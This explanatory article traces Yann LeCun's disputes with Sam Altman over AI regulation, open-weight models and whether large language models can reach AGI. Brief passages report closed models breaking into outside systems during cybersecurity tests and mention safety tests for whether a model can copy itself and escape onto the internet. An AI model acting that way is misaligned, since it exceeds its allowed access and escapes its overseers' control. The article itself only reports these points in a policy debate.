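# Yann LeCun's disagreements with Sam Altman over AGI, risk and openness

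## The October 2023 accusation and its background

Yann LeCun has for years publicly criticised Sam Altman's forecasts about artificial intelligence, warnings about its dangers and proposals for government regulation. LeCun is a French-American computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks. In 2023 he was chief AI scientist at Meta. He has since left, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences lists him as executive chairman of AMI Labs, a research company, and professor at New York University. Altman was president of the startup accelerator Y Combinator from 2014 to 2019. He co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and was its chief executive in 2023, as he is now.

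Both companies built large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained to predict the next piece of text and usually trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. OpenAI's ChatGPT runs on one. Training produces a huge set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. OpenAI kept its weights and sold access through subscriptions and a developer interface. Altman (2023) said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* that only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft held the weights of OpenAI's most powerful models. Meta gave its weights away, and in July 2023 it made its model Llama 2 available free to the public (Fortune, 2023). Models released this way have open weights, meaning anyone can download, run and modify them. People often call them open source, though strictly that also means releasing what others need to study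 and rebuild the system.

The two men also disagree about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. OpenAI's stated mission is to make sure AGI benefits everyone. LeCun rejects the term and thinks LLMs will not reach human-level intelligence.

The October 2023 dispute was about regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the firms it governs, for instance by keeping rivals out. A strict rule on who may release the weights of a powerful model would have affected OpenAI little, since it did not release the weights of its best models, but it could have ended Meta's whole approach.

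### What Altman asked the Senate for

On 16 May 2023 Altman testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. In his written statement, he suggested that the government consider licensing or registration for anyone developing or releasing models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities". He was more definite in the questioning, which Hendrix (2023) published in *Transcript*. When Senator John Kennedy asked for two or three concrete reforms, Altman proposed three: a new agency that would grant and revoke licences above a certain scale of capabilities, safety tests that a model must pass before deployment (such as whether it can copy itself and escape onto the internet), and audits by independent experts.

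Senator Jon Ossoff pressed Altman on which models should require a licence. Altman thought the amount of computation used to train a model would be the easiest measure, but he preferred a threshold based on what the model can do, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licence was meant for models that might come on the way to AGI, not for those of 2023.

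Altman also said more than once that smaller companies, researchers and the open-source community should face lighter regulation, with the pressure falling on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders. GeekWire quoted his call for "incredible scrutiny on us and our competitors". When Senator Peter Welch asked about the dangers of a new agency, Altman himself warned that it could impose a burden that a company like his could handle but a smaller one could not. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry who was testifying beside him, then called this danger regulatory capture and described rules that do nothing except "keep out the little players".

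Altman had anticipated the charge five months before LeCun made it. His assurances covered small open developers, but not one as large as Meta. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* put Llama 2 at about the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and expected Llama 3 to reach GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. If the threshold had been near the frontier, Meta would eventually have needed a licence to give its model away. A revocable licence also suits open weights badly, because OpenAI can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have already downloaded.

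### The Financial Times interview

LeCun first made the accusation in an October 2023 interview with the Financial Times, shortly before the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. He called the regulation of AI research and development "incredibly counterproductive" and said those asking for it "want regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety." He attributed their demands to a "superiority complex", a belief that only they could develop AI safely. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* reported the same remarks.

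LeCun supported the charge with two arguments. He said that people had made similar cases for controlling the early internet, and that it flourished because it stayed open and decentralised. He also compared regulating leading AI models in 2023 to regulating jet airliners in 1925, before they existed, and said a debate on existential risk could wait until somebody had a design for a system that learned as well as a cat.

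The timing argument is weaker against Altman than it seems, because he had told Hirono that the licence was for later, more powerful systems. He and LeCun therefore agreed that the models of the day did not need one, but differed on whether to build the agency in advance. The internet comparison is stronger as an argument for openness, but it assumes that a downloadable AI model is about as hard to misuse as a network protocol. The critics whom the Financial Times contrasted with LeCun rejected that assumption and feared disinformation, cyber warfare and bioterrorism on an industrial scale.

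### The post of 29 October

The dispute became personal on Sunday 29 October, when the physicist Max Tegmark, who had campaigned for a pause in AI development, wrote to LeCun on X asking for "arguments rather than acronyms". In the post, which DailyAI reproduced, Tegmark thanked Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, for seeing that the case for existential risk "can't be refuted with snark and corporate lobbying alone". He listed Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the people who had made that case.

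LeCun responded to the phrase about lobbying by saying that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei "are the ones doing massive corporate lobbying at the moment" and were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". (The Decoder's report of the post named Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, instead of Amodei. LeCun named Amodei, as Tangermann also recorded in *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It*.) He said Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted a ban on open research, but he did not accuse them of the same motive. Two days later he told Hinton that Hinton and Bengio were doing so inadvertently.

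The accusation came as governments were choosing their first rules for frontier models, the most capable ones of the time, and both camps were trying to influence those rules. On Monday 30 October, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than a set amount of computation. The British summit opened that Wednesday, and LeCun attended.

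LeCun argues that if governments believe the prominent scientists and executives who tell them advanced AI could wipe out humanity, they will want to control who builds it and will regulate research and development as well as finished products. In his view, such rules would eliminate open models, either by banning them or by making compliance cost more than a university or a startup can pay. A few companies on the American West Coast and in China would then control all the AI platforms. LeCun also expects AI assistants to replace search engines and become the source of nearly everything people read and learn, so those companies would control what he called "people's entire digital diet". He argues that this would harm democracy and cultural diversity. He proposed instead free, common platforms to which everyone contributes, much as people do to Wikipedia.

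The argument most needs support for its claim that regulation would end open models, and Altman's own testimony provides some. He explained that OpenAI offers its best models only through its own services so that it can watch for misuse and act on it. If a regulator made that practice the safety standard, developers who release weights could not meet it, however careful they were. A company that sincerely believes in its own precautions and recommends them to the legislature may therefore end up shutting out rivals who work differently.

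The claim that ending open models would put a few companies in control is weaker, because that may happen even without regulation. Altman told Senator Cory Booker that only a small number of providers would be able to build the most advanced models, and according to GeekWire he attributed this to the resources required. He saw an advantage in it, since a regulator would have fewer developers to watch. The best open American models of 2023 came from Meta, one of the richest companies in the world, and Meta decided whether they stayed open. Defeating a licensing law would not have changed that. LeCun could fairly reply that one strong, free model lets thousands of people who could never have paid to train their own build on it.

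LeCun's argument also depends on how he weighs the dangers. He later told the Lex Fridman Podcast, in *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, that he saw concentrated power through proprietary AI as "a much bigger danger than everything else". This is obvious if, like LeCun, one puts the chance of catastrophic misuse or loss of control at nearly zero, but someone who puts it at several per cent could accept every other step of his argument and still prefer licensing.

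On 1 November LeCun narrowed his objection. He wrote that regulating the deployment of products was fine, and necessary for life-critical uses such as driving assistance, but he opposed regulating research and development, "particularly with arbitrary limits on computation levels". At the May hearing IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, had similarly favoured rules for particular uses of AI, with no new agency. Altman instead wanted the rules to apply to the model itself, before anyone used it, and had offered a computation threshold as the easiest way to do this.

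### The replies

Hassabis answered on Tuesday 31 October in a CNBC interview, carried in NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering’ claim*. He denied that DeepMind was seeking regulatory capture and said he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments. He sorted the risks into near-term harms such as deepfakes and bias, misuse by bad actors, and the longer-term problem of keeping AGI under control. He argued that it was better to start talking about regulation early than "on the eve of some of these dangerous things happening".

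This is a decent answer to the claim that regulation was premature, but it does much less to address LeCun's worry about open models. It even supports him on one point, because Hassabis described misuse as a question about the proliferation of these systems and access to them. Open release gives the widest access, so whatever Hassabis's motives, his list of risks pointed towards restricting it.

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, accused large technology companies of spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with open source, a charge close to LeCun's. Hinton soon replied that he had left Google so that he could "speak freely about the existential threat". Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) reported the dispute. Hinton's case shows that people without a company to protect held the fear sincerely. It does not refute LeCun's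 accusation, because LeCun had already distinguished the worried scientists from the executives he thought were using them.

Meta had a motive of its own. Gizmodo's *Meta’s Chief AI Guy Says Don’t Regulate Us* portrayed the Financial Times interview as a loyal employee's plea for Meta to be left unregulated. The Decoder suggested that Meta might want its models to become a kind of operating system for AI applications, as Google's Android is for phones, and to make money from services built on them. LeCun alluded to his employer on 31 October, when he wrote that at least one big technology company was releasing its models openly and "not lying about AI existential risk". The Decoder still thought he was sincere, since a researcher of his standing could work wherever he liked.

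Later events favour that reading, because LeCun kept making the argument after he left Meta. In testimony to a British parliamentary group, quoted by the CFA Institute (2026), he said that people need a wide variety of AI assistants for the same reason they need varied news media. He returned to the theme in a keynote at the United Nations' Open Source Week in 2026, which Belshaw transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI*. He is still not a disinterested witness, as AMI Labs competes with the companies he criticises.

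Altman's motives are harder to judge. He told Kennedy that he had no equity in OpenAI and was paid only enough for health insurance. This weakens the idea that he wanted a licence in order to get rich, though a chief executive can want his company to win for other reasons. OpenAI was clearly seeking to influence governments, since Altman had described to the Senate his talks with the White House and with policymakers abroad. LeCun inferred from who would benefit that the purpose was to shut competitors out, but he offered no document or private remark to support this.

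Altman appears never to have answered the post directly. The nearest thing to a reply is his earlier Senate testimony that regulation should spare startups and open-source developers, and his position has since changed. By May 2025, Fortune (2025) reported, he was warning senators against ill-considered rules that would slow American AI. In July 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described the leading AI companies as lobbying hardest for regulation, with critics again fearing regulatory capture.

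## What OpenAI has released and what rules it has asked for

OpenAI's conduct is a better test of LeCun's accusation than guesses about Altman's motives. If OpenAI wanted regulation to shut out open rivals, it would keep asking for rules that fall hardest on them. From 2023 to 2025 it mostly lobbied for lighter rules, and its conduct came close to matching the accusation only in 2026. LeCun has a stronger case about secrecy, because OpenAI did turn away from open research, and its chief scientist admitted that competition was the bigger reason.

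### From publishing to selling access

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Its founders said they would strongly encourage researchers to publish their papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. They also wanted a rival to Google. In a May 2015 email collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman told future co-founder Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

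In private the founders meant something narrower by openness. Sutskever wrote in a 2016 email that it would make sense "to start being less open" as they got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk accepted this, according to emails that OpenAI published after he sued it (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI was therefore already planning to share less when it had no product to protect, which counts against a purely commercial explanation. Outsiders who had believed the 2015 promise could still fairly feel misled.

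OpenAI first retreated from open release with GPT-2 in February 2019. It feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it released a small version, then larger ones, and finally the full weights in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. With GPT-3, in June 2020, it kept the weights private and sold access through an API. The company argued that sales would pay for its research, that few customers could run such a large model themselves, and that it could cut off anyone who misused it. It still published a long paper on how it had built GPT-3.

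In March 2023 OpenAI left GPT-4's size, design and training data out of its technical report on the model, citing both competition and safety. Sutskever told The Verge that the early commitment to open source had been a mistake: "Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that it made no sense to give AGI away if it was going to be enormously powerful. But he also said, seven months before LeCun's post, that safety was "not yet as salient a reason" as competition (quoted in Mollman 2023, *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI*).

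LeCun told Wired in December 2023 that OpenAI had stopped publishing its research, and he repeated the criticism on X in June 2026. The criticism is fair for GPT-4 but too sweeping for OpenAI's work as a whole, since the company released the code and weights of Whisper, its speech recognition model, in 2022.

### The 2022 email and gpt-oss

On 1 October 2022, Altman emailed OpenAI's board to propose releasing a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do it soon, "before Stability or someone else does". (Stability AI had just released the image generator Stable Diffusion with open weights.) He thought such a release would discourage others from "releasing similarly-powerful models" and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". The email came out in Musk's lawsuit, and the software developer Simon Willison posted an extract (Willison,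 2026).

LeCun had no such document in 2023. The email shows that Altman wanted fewer open competitors and had thought about how to achieve that. But his plan was to give users a free model, without help from any regulator, and OpenAI did not carry it out at the time. The email is therefore good evidence of the motive LeCun attributed to Altman, but no evidence of the means. A jury rejected Musk's $150 billion suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the verdict is little help in judging LeCun's accusation because the suit concerned OpenAI's departure from its original purpose, not its treatment of open rivals.

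OpenAI changed course after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open model in January 2025. Altman wrote on Reddit that month that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source. On 5 August, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, under a licence that permits almost any use. Before the release, its researchers trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and judged that it was still below the company's threshold for high risk. OpenAI did not release the training data, so the models are not open source in the strict sense.

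GPT-5 followed two days later, but OpenAI kept its weights closed. In October 2025 OpenAI added versions of the two gpt-oss models tuned to check content against a safety policy. A year after the original release, TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* still counted only the original two as OpenAI's open-weight models. OpenAI now gives some models away but sells access to its best ones.

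### Meta by the same standard

Meta was more open than OpenAI in 2023, though less open than LeCun's rhetoric suggested. Fast Company Middle East pointed out that Meta called Llama 2 open source but kept the training data closed. The licence required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, which affected only a handful of giant competitors. It also forbade developers to use Llama 2's output to improve other LLMs, a ban Meta relaxed in 2024.

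Meta's commitment to open source then weakened. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In the 2026 United Nations keynote that Belshaw transcribed, LeCun said he had tried to persuade Meta's leaders to take a large part in an international open model, but the idea "didn't quite fly". After leaving Meta, he and colleagues at the AI Alliance, a non-profit that promotes open-source AI, started one themselves, called Project Tapestry. Each participating country, company or university trains the shared model on its own data and computers, and the partners exchange the resulting parameters but not their data. Anyone can adapt the finished model.

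Meta still releases model weights. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) links to a recent example, Muse Glimmer, as a model small enough to run on a personal device. Even so, Meta's new caution came from its own management, not from a regulator.

### What OpenAI lobbied for

OpenAI did lobby, but LeCun's description of "massive" lobbying in a 2023 post fits Meta, his employer at the time, better. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI spent $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, while Meta spent more than $24 million in 2024 across all its interests. Altman also had plenty of access to policymakers as a famous chief executive, which spending figures don't measure.

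Capture is harder to establish. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), the fullest study of the question, treats a policy as capture only if it harms the public interest and results from industry influence. Successful lobbying for a good rule is therefore not capture. Altman's 2023 licensing scheme did not become law, so at most he attempted capture, and LeCun also described it as an attempt.

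Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in January and February 2024, and approached nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most of the experts worried that companies would get rules that were too weak, or no rules, which is the opposite of what LeCun described. Companies using policy against competitors came up in only three interviews. One expert said that regulatory barriers to entry did not matter "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs", because the cost already keeps newcomers out. This is a good point about startups, but Meta could pay for the training. The researchers also doubted the sincerity of some corporate accusations of regulatory capture, and listed LeCun's among their examples.

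OpenAI's lobbying fits quite well with the fears experts expressed in seventeen interviews, though the interviews themselves don't show what OpenAI did. In June 2023, TIME published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 over the EU's AI Act. The company argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as high-risk, a category with strict legal duties, and legislators adopted some of the changes it wanted. OpenAI had therefore already lobbied to make one major law less strict when Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency.

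Open developers also sought to weaken the Act. One European expert told Wei and colleagues that companies had pushed for a very broad open-source exemption. LeCun would call this a defence of open research, but by the study's definition it could equally be regulatory capture if it left the public exposed to a dangerous model.

California's SB 1047 was a more direct test of whether OpenAI wanted a law that burdened open rivals more than itself, and OpenAI opposed it. The 2024 bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut down the models they controlled. It would also have exposed them to lawsuits over catastrophic harm. Supporters of open weights, including LeCun and Meta, feared that developers would stop releasing models if they could be liable for what other people did with them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote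 to the bill's author in August 2024, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic judged that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

In May 2025 Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that making companies get government approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous", reversing his 2023 proposal. In March 2025 OpenAI had also asked the White House to protect AI companies from state laws. Wei and colleagues list this use of weak federal rules to override stronger state ones as an example of regulatory capture. LeCun was therefore right that OpenAI tried to shape regulation in its own interest, but in these years that meant seeking less regulation.

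### The argument over open weights in 2026

By the summer of 2026 the leading companies wanted rules again, partly because the Trump administration had started to intervene without them. Axios reported that the administration had twice restricted or delayed access to new models, first Anthropic's and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6. According to *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026), executives who had supported deregulation now called such ad hoc controls worse than anything Biden had proposed. A company facing such controls can want predictable rules without wanting to hurt anyone else.

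Altman proposed a forum led by the United States and modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. According to a July summary by Axios, it would certify countries, companies and safety standards, and countries and companies that refused to comply could lose access to frontier models and markets. Amodei preferred a federal agency that could block a release, and Hassabis preferred an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight. All three wanted to cover only the most powerful models, but startups and open-source developers would find certification much harder than OpenAI would. A strong open model would also weaken the main means of enforcement in Altman's proposal, because nobody can withhold a model that is free to download.

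The same month, the Chinese startup Moonshot released such a model, Kimi K3, which had open weights and rivalled the best American systems, and officials in Washington began to discuss restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI also objected to distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the output of another. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said the scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" and that the company wanted a national framework. OpenAI had not explained how open models would fit into that framework.

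This is the closest OpenAI came after 2023 to doing what LeCun accused it of. A company that sold closed models was telling governments that open ones were dangerous while its chief executive proposed a system of certificates. But it was not asking for a ban, and its support for strict rules was still limited. That same week it endorsed a Massachusetts safety bill without the six-monthly independent tests or civil penalties that Anthropic had supported in another version.

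On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies published a letter defending open weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not initially sign (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). Altman said he wanted the United States to win in both open-source and proprietary AI, according to 杨's report on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *黄仁勋首推、马斯克转发*. OpenAI and Google added their names within days. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, thought they did so because coverage had come to focus on their absence.

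Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argued that open models let startups and universities build on advanced AI without training it from scratch, and let customers avoid dependence on one supplier. It also argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that many outside researchers can find flaws a single company would miss. It added that if everyone relies on a few closed models, one breach or failure can do great damage. The letter conceded that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them. It defended distillation as a widely used technique, but accepted that companies could have legitimate complaints about unlawful copying. OpenAI could sign the letter without formally contradicting its own earlier warnings, but the letter's emphasis was nearly the reverse of theirs.

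The main argument against open weights is loss of control. Hedlin, who wants the United States to develop safer open models, pointed out that users can often remove a model's safeguards. Amodei wrote in July that open models made it "difficult to apply guardrails" or to monitor use, according to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026). He denied ever wanting a ban and asked for compulsory safety tests on both open and closed models. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that summer that their own closed models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. The incidents support the letter's claim that closed models are not inherently safe, but they also show why someone might hesitate to release the same abilities in open weights, which nobody can recall.

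Much depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same model. The signatories said defenders would, but offered no measurements. Britain's AI Security Institute, which Hedlin cited, estimated in July that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber abilities. Defenders with early access to closed models therefore have a few months to fix the vulnerabilities those models find before attackers can download something similar. Restricting American open releases would not lengthen that period much, because most of the capable open models are Chinese. It would also make American researchers and companies more dependent on China, or on OpenAI and its closed competitors.

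Altman has since become more supportive of openness in public. On David Senra's podcast in August he criticised people so worried about the risks that they think "we should trade off a lot of liberty for safety", which TechRadar took as a reference to Amodei. LeCun could have made a similar criticism. But Altman still supported some controls. In July he had talked to the White House about tools that would let the government slow AI development if necessary, Axios reported, and in November he called for limits on superintelligence.

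LeCun's latest version of the accusation is aimed at Amodei. On 22 November 2026 he wrote on X that "Dario's spiel since GPT-2 has always been about hyping the dangers" in order to make open models illegal and stay in control. He compared this to the Ottoman Empire banning the printing press for Arabic, according to *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026). Amodei is in some ways a better target than Altman, since Anthropic did not sign the July letter and, as Masnick noted that month, had never released an open-weight model. But Amodei has asked for tests that would also bind his own company, and Anthropic supported stricter state laws when OpenAI did not. LeCun again offered no document showing that Amodei's fears were a pretext.

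## Whether large language models lead to AGI

LeCun also thinks OpenAI and its competitors are building the wrong kind of machine. In an April 2026 lecture (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026), he said that hundreds of billions of dollars depended on LLMs reaching human-level intelligence, and called the idea "complete BS". Altman thinks the evidence already shows he is wrong. LeCun's best-known mathematical argument is weak. His argument about the physical world is better, although results from 2026 have narrowed it.

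### The compounding-error argument

An LLM writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It picks each token on the basis of the prompt and everything it has written so far, adds it to the text, and repeats. Researchers call this autoregressive generation. LeCun argued in 2023 that it has a built-in flaw, in tweets that the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens then stays correct with probability

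(1 − e)^n

By LeCun's argument, a model with a 1% chance of error at each token has a 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, chance of producing a correct 500-token answer, which is roughly a page of text. LeCun accepted that training could lower the error rate, but said it could never eliminate the problem. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculated that the chance of a correct answer halves about every 70 tokens at a 1% error rate, and that even at 0.1% it still halves about every 700. In September 2025, LeCun was still telling a New York University seminar that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

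The argument rests on a real mechanism. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) explains that once a model makes an error, every later token builds on text that contains it. A wrong step early in a calculation can spoil everything after it.

But the formula assumes that errors are independent, which can't be right for a system that uses its earlier output to generate each new token. An earlier mistake may make another more likely, as LeCun fears, or the model may correct it. The formula also assumes that e is the same for every token and, most importantly, that no error can be undone.

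If the model, or a program checking its work, catches and repairs 99% of its errors, the rate of uncorrected errors falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, and the chance of a correct 500-token answer becomes 0.9999^500, or about 95%. LeCun could fairly reply that this only postpones the failure, since at 50,000 tokens the chance is back to about 0.7%. That is true if the model can't repair an error it missed the first time. But if a model that has made an error recovers with probability r at each later token, the chance that a long answer is correct at its end settles at r/(r + e), where e is the error rate per token. For r = 0.1 and e = 0.01, that is about 91%, and it does not keep falling as the answer gets longer. These repair rates are only illustrations, but they show that the conclusion depends on how well a system corrects itself, and the original formula assumes no correction.

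LeCun conceded part of this in his 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, where he called the independence of errors a strong assumption (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025, *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*). A commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* pointed out that a model reasoning step by step can reach a wrong estimate, then revise it and finish with the right answer. In that case the chance of error rises and then falls, which cannot happen under LeCun's formula.

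Tokens also differ in how much they matter. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) cite a measurement that only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend much on distant context. That is 45 tokens in a 500-token answer, and if only those carry a 1% risk of error each, the answer would be correct 64% of the time. With a fixed 9%, the chance of a correct answer would still fall exponentially with length, though about eleven times more slowly. Arbuzov and colleagues therefore assume that the number of crucial tokens grows more slowly than the text. They have not measured this, and they describe their model as a synthesis of other people's findings. Their better evidence is that taking the majority answer from several attempts raised one model's score on a set of school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points. If nearly every long attempt failed, there would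 be too few correct answers to form a majority.

### Text and the physical world

LeCun's other main argument, which does not depend on the formula, is that the way language models predict text does not work for video. He made it in a debate with Google DeepMind physicist Adam Brown, reported by The Decoder. A model can give a probability to every possible next word because a dictionary is finite, but nobody can list every possible next second of a video, because the world is continuous and too much of it is unpredictable. A system that tries to predict every pixel must guess at details like the movement of each leaf on a tree, and LeCun said twenty years of attempts to learn how the world works this way had failed.

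LeCun also compared how much data LLMs and children learn from. The largest LLMs train on roughly 30 trillion words, which would take a person half a million years to read. He estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes, some 10^14 bytes. (The total would be closer to 10^15 bytes over four years of waking life at 20 megabytes a second, the rate The Decoder gives for the optic nerve.) From this data the child has learned that objects fall and that they still exist when hidden, while no robot can reliably clear a dinner table.

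The comparison between vision and text shows that vision is also a rich source of data, but it doesn't show that text lacks what intelligence needs. Successive moments of vision are nearly identical, so the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Children born blind also learn to reason well with far less visual data. Developers now train leading LLMs on images as well as text.

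Brown argued that simple rules can produce complicated abilities at a large enough scale, as natural selection did. He pointed to models solving Mathematical Olympiad problems that were not in their training data, and to signs that they develop internal circuits for arithmetic that nobody programmed. He did not see progress levelling off. LeCun accepted that LLMs were useful and had superhuman knowledge in text form, but denied that this amounted to understanding physical reality.

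### World models and JEPA

LeCun's alternative is a world model, which he defined at Brown as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the resulting state. A machine with a good world model can simulate possible actions before choosing among them. LeCun complains that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the results of their actions.

In 2022 he proposed the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA) as a design for learning such a model. One network, the encoder, turns each image or stretch of video into a list of numbers that represents its content. Another, the predictor, uses the representation of what is visible to predict the representation of what is hidden or comes next. Training reduces the gap between the predicted representation and the real one, so the system doesn't have to reproduce pixels and can ignore details it cannot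 predict. However, the encoder could give every image the same representation, which would make the predictions accurate but useless. Much of the technical work on JEPA goes into preventing this.

The best-known test on real robots is Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, a project at Meta with LeCun among its authors. They trained the encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. To plan, the system encodes a picture of the goal and searches for the sequence of actions whose predicted outcome is closest to it:

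minimise ‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_goal‖

P is the predictor, the a's are candidate actions, s is the arm's current position, and z and z_goal represent the current camera image and the goal picture. The robot carries out the first action, takes a new camera image and plans again.

Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2 on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, running each task ten times in each laboratory. The arm picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a model that learns by imitating demonstrations, succeeded in 15% and 10%. They also tested Cosmos, which plans by generating video, an approach close to what LeCun says will not work. In one laboratory, Cosmos never completed the pick-and-place task and took four minutes to choose each action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2.

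Those results support LeCun's idea, but only on a narrow set of tasks. The robot needed pictures of two intermediate stages as well as the finished result, so people had already done part of the planning. The researchers also had to try several camera positions to find one that worked well. They reported that the model's predictions became less accurate the further ahead they went, because it feeds each prediction into the next. LeCun's preferred architecture therefore also has a compounding-error problem, which V-JEPA 2 handles by checking the real situation after every step, as a good LLM system might.

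### AMI Labs

LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta, and set up AMI Labs to pursue world models. The company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 from investors including Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). AMI Labs plans to sell to industries where reliability matters, such as robotics, healthcare and industrial process control, and promises open publications and open source. In June it still had no product and only about a dozen staff, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026).

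Its research has started to appear. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), co-authored by LeCun, addressed the difficulty of planning far ahead by stacking several world models. The top level makes a rough long-term plan, and each level below works out how to reach the next point in that plan. In a simulated maze that a four-legged robot had to navigate from camera images, a single-level model succeeded 18% of the time, while a three-level model succeeded 73% of the time and used less computation for planning. The higher levels retained information about the robot's location but not the exact position of its legs, which is the kind of abstraction LeCun had hoped for.

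On tasks that involved handling objects, however, the higher levels discarded little detail, and the three-level model performed poorly on one of these tasks, probably because it had too little training data. Zhang and colleagues used recorded video of real robots to check the quality of the model's plans, but did not run those plans on a robot.

For *RoboJEPA*, a larger project of the same month, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on data from 12 kinds of robot. The work came from Meta, and LeCun was not an author, although French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) credited it to AMI Labs. Prediction error fell along a regular curve as computation increased, and planning improved with it. In simulation, only models with at least 2 billion parameters could solve the tasks that involved moving objects. World models seem to improve with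 scale much as LLMs do. That fits LeCun's position, since he objects to scaling the wrong architecture, but his alternative may need the kind of spending he mocks.

### Altman's case

Altman once sounded closer to LeCun. In Cambridge in November 2023, he said that OpenAI could push LLMs a good deal further but that AGI would need "another breakthrough", because learning to copy human text would not lead to new physics. In January 2025, he wrote in his blog post *Reflections* that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it".

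Between the two statements, in September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for reaching good results, so the model can learn methods nobody wrote down for it to copy. Altman may have come to see this as the missing breakthrough. This training weakens the view that LLMs only imitate text, and it gives the model practice at finding its own mistakes.

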